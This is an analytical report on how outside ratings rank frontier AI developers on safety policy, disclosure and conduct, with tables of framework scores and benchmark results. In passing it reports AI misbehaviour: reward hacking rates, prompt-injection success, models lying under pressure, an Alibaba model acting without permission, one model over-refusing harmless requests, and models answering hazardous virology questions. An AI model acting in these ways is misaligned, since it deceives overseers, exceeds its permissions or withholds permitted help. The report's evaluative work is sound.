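# How rankings of frontier AI developers change when conduct counts for more than written policy

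## What the ratings measure: written policy, disclosure and conduct

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2023, several outside organisations have rated these companies on safety, which roughly means how well a company looks for severe risks in its models, limits the ones it finds, and behaves when something goes wrong. Some raters rely mostly on what the companies have written and published, while others give more weight to what the companies and their models have done.

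Five of the companies are American or American-owned: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). Some 2026 sources, including the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), call xAI "SpaceXAI". Three of the companies are Chinese: Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (which makes the GLM models); Alibaba Cloud (Qwen); and DeepSeek.

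Outsiders rate AI developers because the companies wrote many of the rules on severe risk themselves and can rewrite them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. In July 2026 its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier promises to pause. That finding led Axios to worry, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the voluntary system had started to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

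### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most of these promises are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will find, measure and limit severe risks from their models. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, including all five of the American developers above and none of the three Chinese ones.

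In most frameworks, the company picks a few threats, typically biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each, it sets a capability threshold, meaning what a model would have to be able to do for the risk to become severe, and commits to testing whether its models have reached it. If one has, the company must better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and strengthen its safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires adequate safeguards before release once a model reaches the "High" threshold, and during development once it reaches "Critical". Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop if the safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight, but it counted 2025 texts, some of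 which the companies have since replaced.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a new model. It describes the tests the developer ran, the results, and the safeguards it added. Outsiders checking whether a company kept to its framework usually start with the system card, although the company wrote both documents.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company can write and publish one but fail to implement it or comply with it.

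### One policy, four kinds of evidence

Whistleblowing policies set out how staff can report wrongdoing and what protection they get. They best show the differences between written policy, disclosure and conduct, because the Future of Life Institute assessed several aspects of them at each company. An outsider might want to know whether a policy exists, whether the public can read it, whether the company follows it, and whether staff who report problems go unpunished.

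The Institute scored the text of each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, drawn mostly from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Scores were much lower for xAI (1.0), Alibaba Cloud (0.5), and DeepSeek and Z.ai (both zero). A zero means only that the Institute had no information, so DeepSeek may still have a policy.

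A company can score well for the text of its whistleblowing policy without publishing it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have put a full policy online. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its arrangements in reply to the Institute's survey and scored slightly above OpenAI. Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the public cannot access.

Almost nothing is known about whether the companies follow these policies. OpenAI's policy earned full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, whereas Anthropic's got zero on both, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI meets its deadlines. Every company scored zero on measuring how its system performs, such as by tracking how long investigations take and how many reporters suffer retaliation. This standard is achievable. The Institute cites Microsoft,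 Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems and publish annual statistics.

There is more to go on about punishment, but it is patchy and hard to compare:

- Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with $50,000 at stake for each breach.
- Alibaba dismissed an employee in 2021 after she had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault.
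- OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 who had opposed a planned erotica feature. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as the reason.
- A Google sales employee in London claimed that the company had retaliated against her for whistleblowing, and a judge dismissed the claim.

The Institute found no reported cases for DeepSeek or Z.ai. Some of its reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that there was no retaliation on record. The lack of reports could mean that nobody was punished, that nobody dared to report, or that no journalist was looking.

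Meta's policy and conduct contradict each other less than the policy's respectable average score suggests. The policy scored zero on the one point that bears directly on the Wynn-Williams dispute, an explicit statement that non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. Anyone who checked for that statement would have had a warning. Alibaba Cloud's grade is harder to explain. It received a D- for governance and Z.ai an F, although Alibaba is the one with a documented dismissal. Both are ordinary for-profit companies, and the visible difference in Alibaba's favour is a code of ethics with a few lines on reporting. The Institute quotes some reviewers' comments, which fault Alibaba for retaliating against the employee, but keeps their individual grades confidential. It looks as though Alibaba's few lines on reporting outweighed the dismissal when compared with Z.ai, which had neither,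 but this is a guess.

Whether a company has a whistleblowing policy, and what the policy contains, is evidence about written policy. Publishing it is disclosure. Whether the company follows it and does not retaliate against whistleblowers is conduct. The same distinctions apply to most safety topics. A company can write a testing procedure, publish it and carry it out on schedule, and its release may or may not turn out to be dangerous.

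### Company acts and model behaviour

Conduct includes both what a company does and how its released models behave. Firing a critic is the company's own conduct. A model that helps a user plan a crime, or cheats on a task it cannot complete, is a product failure that reflects the company's training choices, perhaps unintentionally. A company could in principle treat its staff terribly and still release a model that refuses every harmful request.

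Model behaviour is far easier to test, because outsiders can run the model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the first results from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks and was created by Gray Swan, a safety start-up. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Google is therefore near the bottom or at the top depending on the test and the model, and anyone turning such results into a company score has to choose which to use.

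Two other trackers test models in a similar way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched an index that scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get round refusals. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measures the strength of models' safeguards.

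A single incident can involve both the model's conduct and the company's. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted a case in which an Alibaba Cloud model took actions without permission, and gave the company credit for dealing with it properly.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Summer 2026 edition of the Index covers nine companies, the eight above and Mistral of France, on 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator is a single item, such as bug bounties; a domain is a group of indicators that reviewers grade together. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and the other four did not. (Answering it is also one of the 37 indicators.)

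The Institute does not sort its domains by kind of evidence, but its definitions allow a rough sorting.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, bug bounties | Company acts, largely as the company reports them |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmarks, technical safeguards, incidents, military use | Model behaviour and company acts |
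| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published framework | Written policy |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling far more capable AI, internal monitoring, research | Written policy and company acts |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing | Written policy, disclosure and company acts |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, pledges signed, incident reporting, stance on regulation | Mostly disclosure |

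Seven independent AI researchers and governance specialists read this evidence and gave each company a letter grade per domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. They graded against absolute standards, so in theory every company could get an A. The Institute also gave them a summary of Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies must follow binding rules on, for example, security assessments before release, and may have less reason to publish voluntary promises. It let the reviewers decide how much allowance to make for this.

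The Institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers (A is 4.0, C+ is 2.3, F is 0), averages them within each domain, and takes the plain average of the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for one sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. Indicators have no fixed weights within a domain, and each reviewer decides what matters most.

If a reviewer weighed all indicators in a domain equally, one Safety Frameworks indicator would be worth 1/24 of the overall score (about 4.2%) and one Information Sharing indicator 1/60 (about 1.7%). Three of the four governance indicators cover whistleblowing: how open the policy is, how good it is, and the track record. The two policy indicators would together be worth 8.3% of the overall score, twice as much as the track record. The real weights may have been quite different, and nobody outside the panel can work them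 out because individual grades are confidential.

The published letter grades are also less precise than the scores behind them. Averaging Anthropic's six domain letters gives 2.55, while the Institute's own figure, from unrounded scores, is 2.66. The difference matters most when companies' scores are close. Averaging the letters puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, 0.68 to 0.57, but the published overall scores put Z.ai ahead, 0.88 to 0.87, which is effectively a tie. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the scorecard, which fits the scale, but as a C+ in the text of the results.

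The Summer 2026 edition was still current at the start of December 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's home page listed it among recent projects and showed no winter successor. The previous winter edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December, so a new one may come soon. The editions are not interchangeable. Winter 2025 covered eight companies and had seven indicators under Current Harms, to which Summer 2026 added two conduct indicators, on safety incidents and military use. xAI fell from fourth with 1.17 in the winter edition to seventh with 0.65 in the summer one. Neither edition covers events after early June 2026.

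### The other ratings

Several other raters assess some of the same things. SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in risk management, scores published frameworks, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores disclosure. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch and a study of the companies' White House commitments focus more on what companies did. Stein-Perlman also runs AISafetyClaims.org, which covers the companies' claims about their models, and the OECD has compared companies' answers under a G7 reporting scheme.

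| Rating | What it covers | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Nine companies in six domains | Written policy, disclosure, company acts, model behaviour |
| SaferAI ratings | Published safety frameworks | Written policy |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What developers reveal about their models | Disclosure |
| OECD comparison | Answers to the G7 reporting scheme | Disclosure |
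| AISafetyClaims.org | Safety claims that companies make for their models | Disclosure |
| AI Lab Watch | What companies do to avert catastrophic risks | Company acts, with written policy and disclosure |
| White House commitments study | Whether companies kept their pledges | Company acts, as far as public evidence goes |
| Gray Swan, Frontier Hazard Tracker | 17 benchmarks of hazardous behaviour | Model behaviour |
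| Artificial Analysis, Safety Index | Refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones | Model behaviour |
| FAR.AI, AI Security Leaderboard | Strength of models' safeguards | Model behaviour |

None of these ratings measures conduct alone, at least if conduct includes what both the company and its models do. The three trackers at the bottom come closest to relying only on observation, but they don't cover whether a company tested a model before using it internally or how it treated an employee who objected. The ratings that do cover the company's actions combine them with its documents.

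Raters have to rely on the companies for much of their information about conduct. iAfrica notes that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing. Journalists, courts and leaks fill some gaps, as in the whistleblowing cases. For the rest, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Its Risk Assessment domain is meant to grade tests companies have carried out, not ones they have promised, but reviewers learn about many of the completed tests from the companies' own system cards and survey answers.

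This can work against a candid company. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI disclosed the timing of its external testing relative to its internal use of a model. The outside testers finished after a period of broad use inside the company, and the Institute recommended that OpenAI assess those risks before broad internal use. The other eight disclosed nothing about this timing, and none of them received that recommendation.

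## The order when documents are scored

SaferAI rates only each company's published safety framework, not its system cards, research papers or other publications. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to twelve companies, the same twelve that METR counted in December 2025. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all public documents. The researchers narrowed the scope because a framework is a standing promise, whereas a research paper may describe something a company tried once and dropped. They also didn't want large companies to gain an advantage simply by publishing more.

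### How SaferAI scores a framework

The researchers adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in older dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification**: whether the company looks for known and unknown risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation**: whether it states how much risk it will accept and sets thresholds to match.
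- **Risk treatment**: which safeguards it promises, and how it will check that they work and keep working.
- **Risk governance**: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, who audits them, and what the public gets to see.

Within each dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by how much they thought each one mattered.

A framework can get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on a criterion. Zero means it doesn't mention the subject, 10% means it barely does, and 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency. This produced 780 scores, each with a quotation from the framework, the reasoning, and a suggestion for improvement. Readers can check any score against the text, which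 they can't do with the Future of Life Institute's confidential grades.

All the scores are low, partly because the researchers chose an aspirational benchmark. A company that copied its rivals' best passage on every criterion would still score only 51% according to the paper's results section, or 54% according to its abstract.

A low score does not prove poor practice, and the paper acknowledges that documents may not reflect what a company does. The criteria also do not measure how good a promised process is. A company could score well for defining a clear capability threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

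### One criterion for Meta and Google DeepMind

One of the 65 criteria covers risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. To score well, a framework must define this limit for every type of risk, either with numbers, such as a count of deaths, or by describing a scenario.

Meta scored 75%. Its framework names the outcomes Meta wants to prevent under each type of risk, including "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams". Google DeepMind scored 10%. Its thresholds mark when a model poses a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the framework defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". Google DeepMind also declined to set a tolerance for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

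xAI fell between them with 50%. It gave actual numbers, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but only for misuse by people and not for loss of control over a model.

I would not conclude from Meta's 75% that the company has said how much risk it will accept. A list of disasters to prevent leaves open how likely a disaster has to be before the company stops. SaferAI covers probability in a separate criterion, where Meta got 10% for expressing hope that researchers would get better at quantifying risks. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

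This one criterion may decide the order of the two companies. Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind scored 20%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a 65-point difference on one of them would change the overall score by one point, which is Meta's whole lead. The criteria do not count equally, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller.

Google DeepMind did better on other points. It got 50% for explaining why its safeguards fit its thresholds, the highest score of any company, while Meta got 25%. Both scored 75% for describing how well they would protect model weights at each level of capability. Google DeepMind also got 50% on a separate criterion for quantifying that protection, because it used security levels that rank defences by the strength of the attacker they can withstand, developed by the research organisation RAND.

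Both companies have since published new versions, but the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets suggest that the contrast on risk tolerance remains. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version separates severe harm from significant but less than severe harm, without describing either in detail. Meta's version from the same month names eight outcomes: three for cyberattacks, three for chemical and biological weapons, and two for loss of control.

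### SaferAI's scores for the five American developers

| Developer | July 2025 ratings | Paper, overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

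The median score of the twelve companies in the paper was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework.

Anthropic's first place depends on governance, where it led by 14 points and was the only company to document anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. OpenAI scored higher on identification and analysis, and Anthropic was only three points ahead on treatment. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, with the rest split evenly between the other dimensions, OpenAI would be first.

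Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is no safer. Google DeepMind would pass Meta if risk treatment counted for slightly more than a third of the total instead of a quarter. The paper also gives two figures for Meta's risk analysis, 27% in its tables and 30% in the text. With the higher figure, Meta's overall score would be 22%. Meta would still be ahead, but an error of that size matters when the gap is so small.

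xAI's low score comes almost entirely from one dimension. It matched Google DeepMind exactly on identification and analysis and beat it on governance. Its description of how someone might use AI to build a biological or chemical weapon, in five concrete steps, was the best example of published risk modelling in any framework. But it got only 5% for risk treatment. On protecting model weights it scored zero, having written little more than that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

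Raters can also disagree about what a promise means. One SaferAI criterion covers whether a company will halt development if it can't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all got 50%, the highest score, and Google DeepMind got 25% or less. METR, which notes whether a framework contains a given element without scoring it, includes Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development but credits xAI only with conditions for halting deployment. xAI had written that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable", which reads more like a promise about a model already in use. SaferAI's 50% for xAI looks generous to me, especially given its own rule about "may" and "will".

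### How SaferAI's order has changed since 2024

SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, covered six companies, according to Chow's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024). Anthropic led, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", Meta and Mistral were "very weak", and xAI came last with 0 out of 5. These results are hard to compare with later ones because SaferAI used a different scale and read all of each company's public documents.

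Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that SaferAI had switched to scoring frameworks on the 65 criteria by its July 2025 ratings. OpenAI and Meta both overtook Google DeepMind, with OpenAI taking second place. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google did some good safety research but scored low because its policies contained few solid commitments.

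xAI went from zero to 18%, only two points behind Google DeepMind. By then it had a draft framework to score. The final version, in August 2025, left out specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft, and xAI's score in the paper is two points lower. The missing thresholds probably explain at least part of the drop.

The order of the five companies is the same in the paper as in July 2025, but SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The paper's scores predate that update and cover frameworks that three of the companies have since replaced. Anthropic published a new version in February 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta did so in April. OpenAI and xAI still had their 2025 frameworks in June 2026. The paper's order may therefore be out of date.

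The top place is the most likely to have changed. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% on the halting criterion because the old version of its policy committed it to pause training. The new version only commits Anthropic to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point overall, which is equivalent to four points in a single dimension. If the halting criterion makes up 8% of its dimension and Anthropic's score on it fell from 50% to zero, the two companies would be tied, all else being equal.

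The new version of Anthropic's policy also requires a report on the risks of the company's systems every three to six months, with outside review. This requirement could raise Anthropic's score on other criteria.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades for frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's Safety Frameworks domain also assesses this kind of document, but it is not fully independent of SaferAI's work. Its four indicators are SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI shared its underlying evidence. The Institute's reviewers did their own grading, without SaferAI's fixed weights. They read newer texts than the paper covers, and they also graded companies that have no framework.

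| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Framework graded in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) and Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) and Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) |
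| xAI | D+ | D | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | None |
| DeepSeek | F | F | None |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | None |

Anthropic's grade went up even though reviewers in the same edition condemned it for weakening its framework. One wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers also judged the framework the most detailed, with definitions, risk tiers, a responsible officer and outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures. The panel seems to have given the added detail more weight than the lost pause commitment.

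Part of that detail is in a second document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines the risks it covers as more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in damage. California's Senate Bill 53 uses almost the same definition. Stelling and colleagues knew of the compliance framework but scored only the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they considered more comprehensive. The choice of document can therefore affect a company's score for risk tolerance.

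Google DeepMind's grade fell even though it had extended its framework to cover more risks. Reviewers thought it had in effect voided its earlier pause commitment, and they criticised it for lacking a clear decision-making authority and an audit. Meta's grade rose after it added loss-of-control risks to its framework, although reviewers said it had also backslid on its pause commitment. It isn't obvious why similar retreats hurt Google DeepMind's grade more than Meta's or Anthropic's, since all three had added something reviewers liked.

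xAI is an odder case, because its August 2025 framework was already public when the Future of Life Institute published the winter edition. The company lost a third of a grade for what appears to be the same text. The panel gained a member between the two editions, and letter grades come from averages, so a small shift in opinion could have pushed xAI below a boundary.

The remaining disagreement with SaferAI is over Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their own narrow focus on explicit commitments, while other raters also consider research and system cards. That may explain why the Institute's overall scores favour Google DeepMind, but it can't fully explain why the Safety Frameworks grades, which are meant to cover frameworks, do too.

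The Institute's reviewers and SaferAI mostly noticed the same strengths, Meta's threat modelling and Google DeepMind's use of RAND's security levels, but they seem to have disagreed about how much each should count. The gap between the companies has also shrunk, from a full grade in the winter to a third of a grade in the summer. The order of the two companies isn't secure in either rating.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

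Safety frameworks contain little information about how a company built its model, what data it used, or how people use the model after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies out of 100 on this kind of disclosure. It is the third edition of an annual rating led by Stanford University researchers and appeared in December 2025, so the next may be due soon.

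Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates companies on 100 indicators. According to the project's home page, the researchers updated the list in 2025 and made several indicators harder to satisfy, so that companies could not earn points for uninformative disclosures. They also rated DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. One author, Kevin Klyman, started a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised all the scores, and took no further part in the project.

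Of the developers compared here, Anthropic scored highest with 46, followed by Google with 41, OpenAI with 35, DeepSeek with 32, Meta with 31, Alibaba with 26 and xAI with 14. Z.ai was not among the 13 companies scored. IBM, which is outside this comparison, scored 95, more than twice Anthropic's score.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). Much of this drop could be due to the harder indicators, but the figures don't show how much. Some companies fell further than others. *Do know about the AI transparency index?*, a post on the developer site DEV Community, puts the drop at 29 points for Meta and 14 for OpenAI. Adding these to the 2025 scores gives 2024 scores of 60 for Meta and 49 for OpenAI, so Meta went from 11 points ahead of OpenAI to four behind.

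A change of indicators can lower one company's score more than another's, even if neither has become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* nevertheless attributes the differences between companies to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to the scoring method, since the industry as a whole has little incentive either way.

DeepSeek has no published safety framework, and the Institute failed it on that domain, yet it scored higher on transparency than Meta and more than twice as high as xAI. DeepSeek releases its model weights, but that alone doesn't explain its score, because Alibaba releases weights too and ranked below Meta. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal what data the company used to train the model.

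The Future of Life Institute's Information Sharing domain also rates disclosure, but the result for DeepSeek is the opposite. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI each got a D, and DeepSeek came last of the eight with a D-.

The two ratings cover different information. Five of the Institute's ten indicators concern whether a company takes part in voluntary schemes or endorses statements: the G7 reporting scheme, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, a statement on superintelligence, and the Institute's own survey. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments or answer the survey. A company that published a lot about its training data but signed nothing could do well on Stanford's index and badly on the Institute's.

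### Where the document ratings disagree

Anthropic is first in all four ratings, and xAI is always last among the five American developers. The order of the companies in between varies. OpenAI is second on frameworks but third on Stanford's index, while Google DeepMind is second, third or fourth, depending on the rating.

A rank correlation roughly measures how far two orders agree, from 1 when they are identical to -1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the five American developers, the Institute's framework grades have a correlation of 0.9 with SaferAI's order and 0.9 with Stanford's index. The correlation between SaferAI's order and Stanford's index is 0.7. These numbers are weak evidence because, with only five companies, two random orders would have a correlation of at least 0.7 about one time in nine.

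Adding the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek lowers the correlation between the Institute's framework grades and Stanford's index from 0.9 to 0.71, mostly because of DeepSeek.

SaferAI's order leaves out all three Chinese developers because it covers only companies with a published framework. Z.ai promised one at the Seoul summit and hasn't delivered it, while Alibaba and DeepSeek made no such promise. All three signed a set of Chinese safety commitments in 2025, but SaferAI does not score those. Stanford's index omits Z.ai. The Institute is the only one of these raters to cover all eight developers, so any comparison of Z.ai with the others on documents depends on its panel alone.

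The table gives each developer's place among those of the eight that a rating covers, with its score or grade in brackets.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, Safety Frameworks | *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Future of Life Institute, Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (34%) | 1 (B-) | 1 (46) | 1 (B+) |
| OpenAI | 2 (33%) | 2 (C+) | 3 (35) | Joint 2 (B-) |
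| Google DeepMind | 4 (20%) | 3 (C) | 2 (41, as Google) | Joint 2 (B-) |
| Meta | 3 (21%) | 4 (C-) | 5 (31) | 4 (D+) |
| xAI | 5 (16%) | 5 (D) | 7 (14) | Joint 5 (D) |
| Z.ai | Not rated | Joint 6 (D-) | Not rated | Joint 5 (D) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Joint 6 (D-) | 6 (26) | Joint 5 (D) |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | 8 (F) | 4 (32) | 8 (D-) |

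## The order when behaviour is scored

Anthropic came first in every document rating, and xAI came last of the five American developers. Of the ratings of behaviour, only the Current Harms domain of the Future of Life Institute's index includes all eight developers. The Institute says this domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes".

In summer 2026 Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a C-, Meta and DeepSeek a D-, and xAI and Mistral an F. On the reviewers' scale, a C means occasional moderate failures with serious harms mostly controlled, and an F means widespread failures with serious harms uncontrolled. The top of the order is almost the same as in the framework grades. Lower down, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no safety framework, are ahead of Meta, and xAI is last.

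Four of the domain's nine indicators are sets of benchmarks, three concern safeguards and privacy, and the two new ones concern major incidents and military use. Nobody outside the panel knows how the reviewers weighted the indicators, but the Institute published the evidence it gave the reviewers, so readers can rank the developers on parts of it.

### The order on benchmarks alone

The four sets of benchmarks test different things:

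- **HELM Safety**, from Stanford, combines five tests of how a model handles violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.
- **AIR-Bench** puts 5,694 requests to a model, in 314 risk categories taken from regulations and company policies, and measures how many it properly refuses.
- **TrustLLM** uses more than 30 datasets to score truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.
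- **The Center for AI Safety's dashboard** has six tests, which include resisting malicious instructions, not lying under pressure and not being overconfident. Its creators chose traits that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

The Institute collected the results in May 2026. Lower scores are better on the dashboard, and higher scores are better on the others. The last column shows each developer's average place among the seven with scores, with tied developers sharing a place.

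| Developer | Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Dashboard | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | 2.4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | 2.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | 3.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | 5.0 |
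| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | 6.3 |

Meta is missing because the Institute had no results for its model, Muse Spark. Meta's D- therefore rests entirely on the other five indicators.

Averaging places is crude because it treats a gap of 0.01 like a gap of 0.1, but the resulting order still differs noticeably from the panel's grades. Alibaba Cloud beat Google DeepMind on all four benchmarks but got a lower grade. xAI matched or beat Google DeepMind on all four but finished two full grades lower.

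Some of the published averages are also doubtful. Google DeepMind's 0.87 on HELM Safety covers only four of the five tests. It leaves out a zero on the test for social discrimination, which would lower the average to 0.70. Leaving it out may be fair, because the test counts only exact matches and a leading model that scores zero has probably answered in a format that the scoring software didn't recognise. On AIR-Bench, Google DeepMind's total of 0.77 is lower than all four of its component scores, which run from 0.81 to 0.85, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

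Alibaba Cloud has no score on the test of AI agents' resistance to attack, so its dashboard average leaves that test out. Most of the other developers did badly on it. If all seven were ranked on the other five tests alone, Alibaba Cloud would fall from fifth to last, and xAI would pass OpenAI to come second.

With all three averages corrected (using 0.83 as Google DeepMind's AIR-Bench score), Anthropic and OpenAI remain in the top two places. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai tie for third, and Google DeepMind drops behind DeepSeek to last. The benchmark evidence for the top two is therefore fairly clear, and it doesn't support the joint second place that the panel gave Google DeepMind.

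### How the Chinese models behave

The Chinese models behave differently from one another, which the averages don't show. GLM 5.1 scored best on AIR-Bench, which rewards refusing. But on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that tests the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 0.46, the lowest of the seven. Claude, GPT-5.5, Grok, DeepSeek's model and Qwen all scored at least 0.90. The most likely explanation is that GLM also refuses harmless requests.

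The dashboard includes hazardous questions in expert virology that a model ought to refuse. The Institute calls the score a refusal rate but also says that lower is better, so it is presumably the share of questions the model answered. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek's scored 100, Qwen 99.5 and GLM 98.4. Some American models also scored high, with Gemini at 99.5 and GPT-5.5 at 84. Only Claude (42.3) and Grok (43.9) seem to have refused more than half.

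Z.ai's best result on the dashboard came from a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. GLM scored 15.8, slightly better than Claude's 17.1 and far better than Gemini's 53.8. GPT-5.5 did best with 9.9. When attackers tried to make AI agents misbehave, GPT-5.5 and Claude scored in the low forties, Gemini scored 68, GLM scored 75.8, and Grok and DeepSeek's model both scored about 90.

Of the three Chinese developers, only DeepSeek ranks poorly on nearly everything. It came last or joint last on three of the four benchmarks.

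### Safeguards, watermarks and privacy

Benchmark scores measure a model as its developer releases it, so they are less informative if anyone can change the model afterwards. DeepSeek and Z.ai release the weights of their best models. Users can retrain those weights to remove the refusals, and the Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards to prevent this. The other six developers keep the weights of their best models private, although several release the weights of weaker ones. GLM's 0.94 on AIR-Bench is therefore a weaker guide to what a determined criminal could get out of the model than Claude's 0.86.

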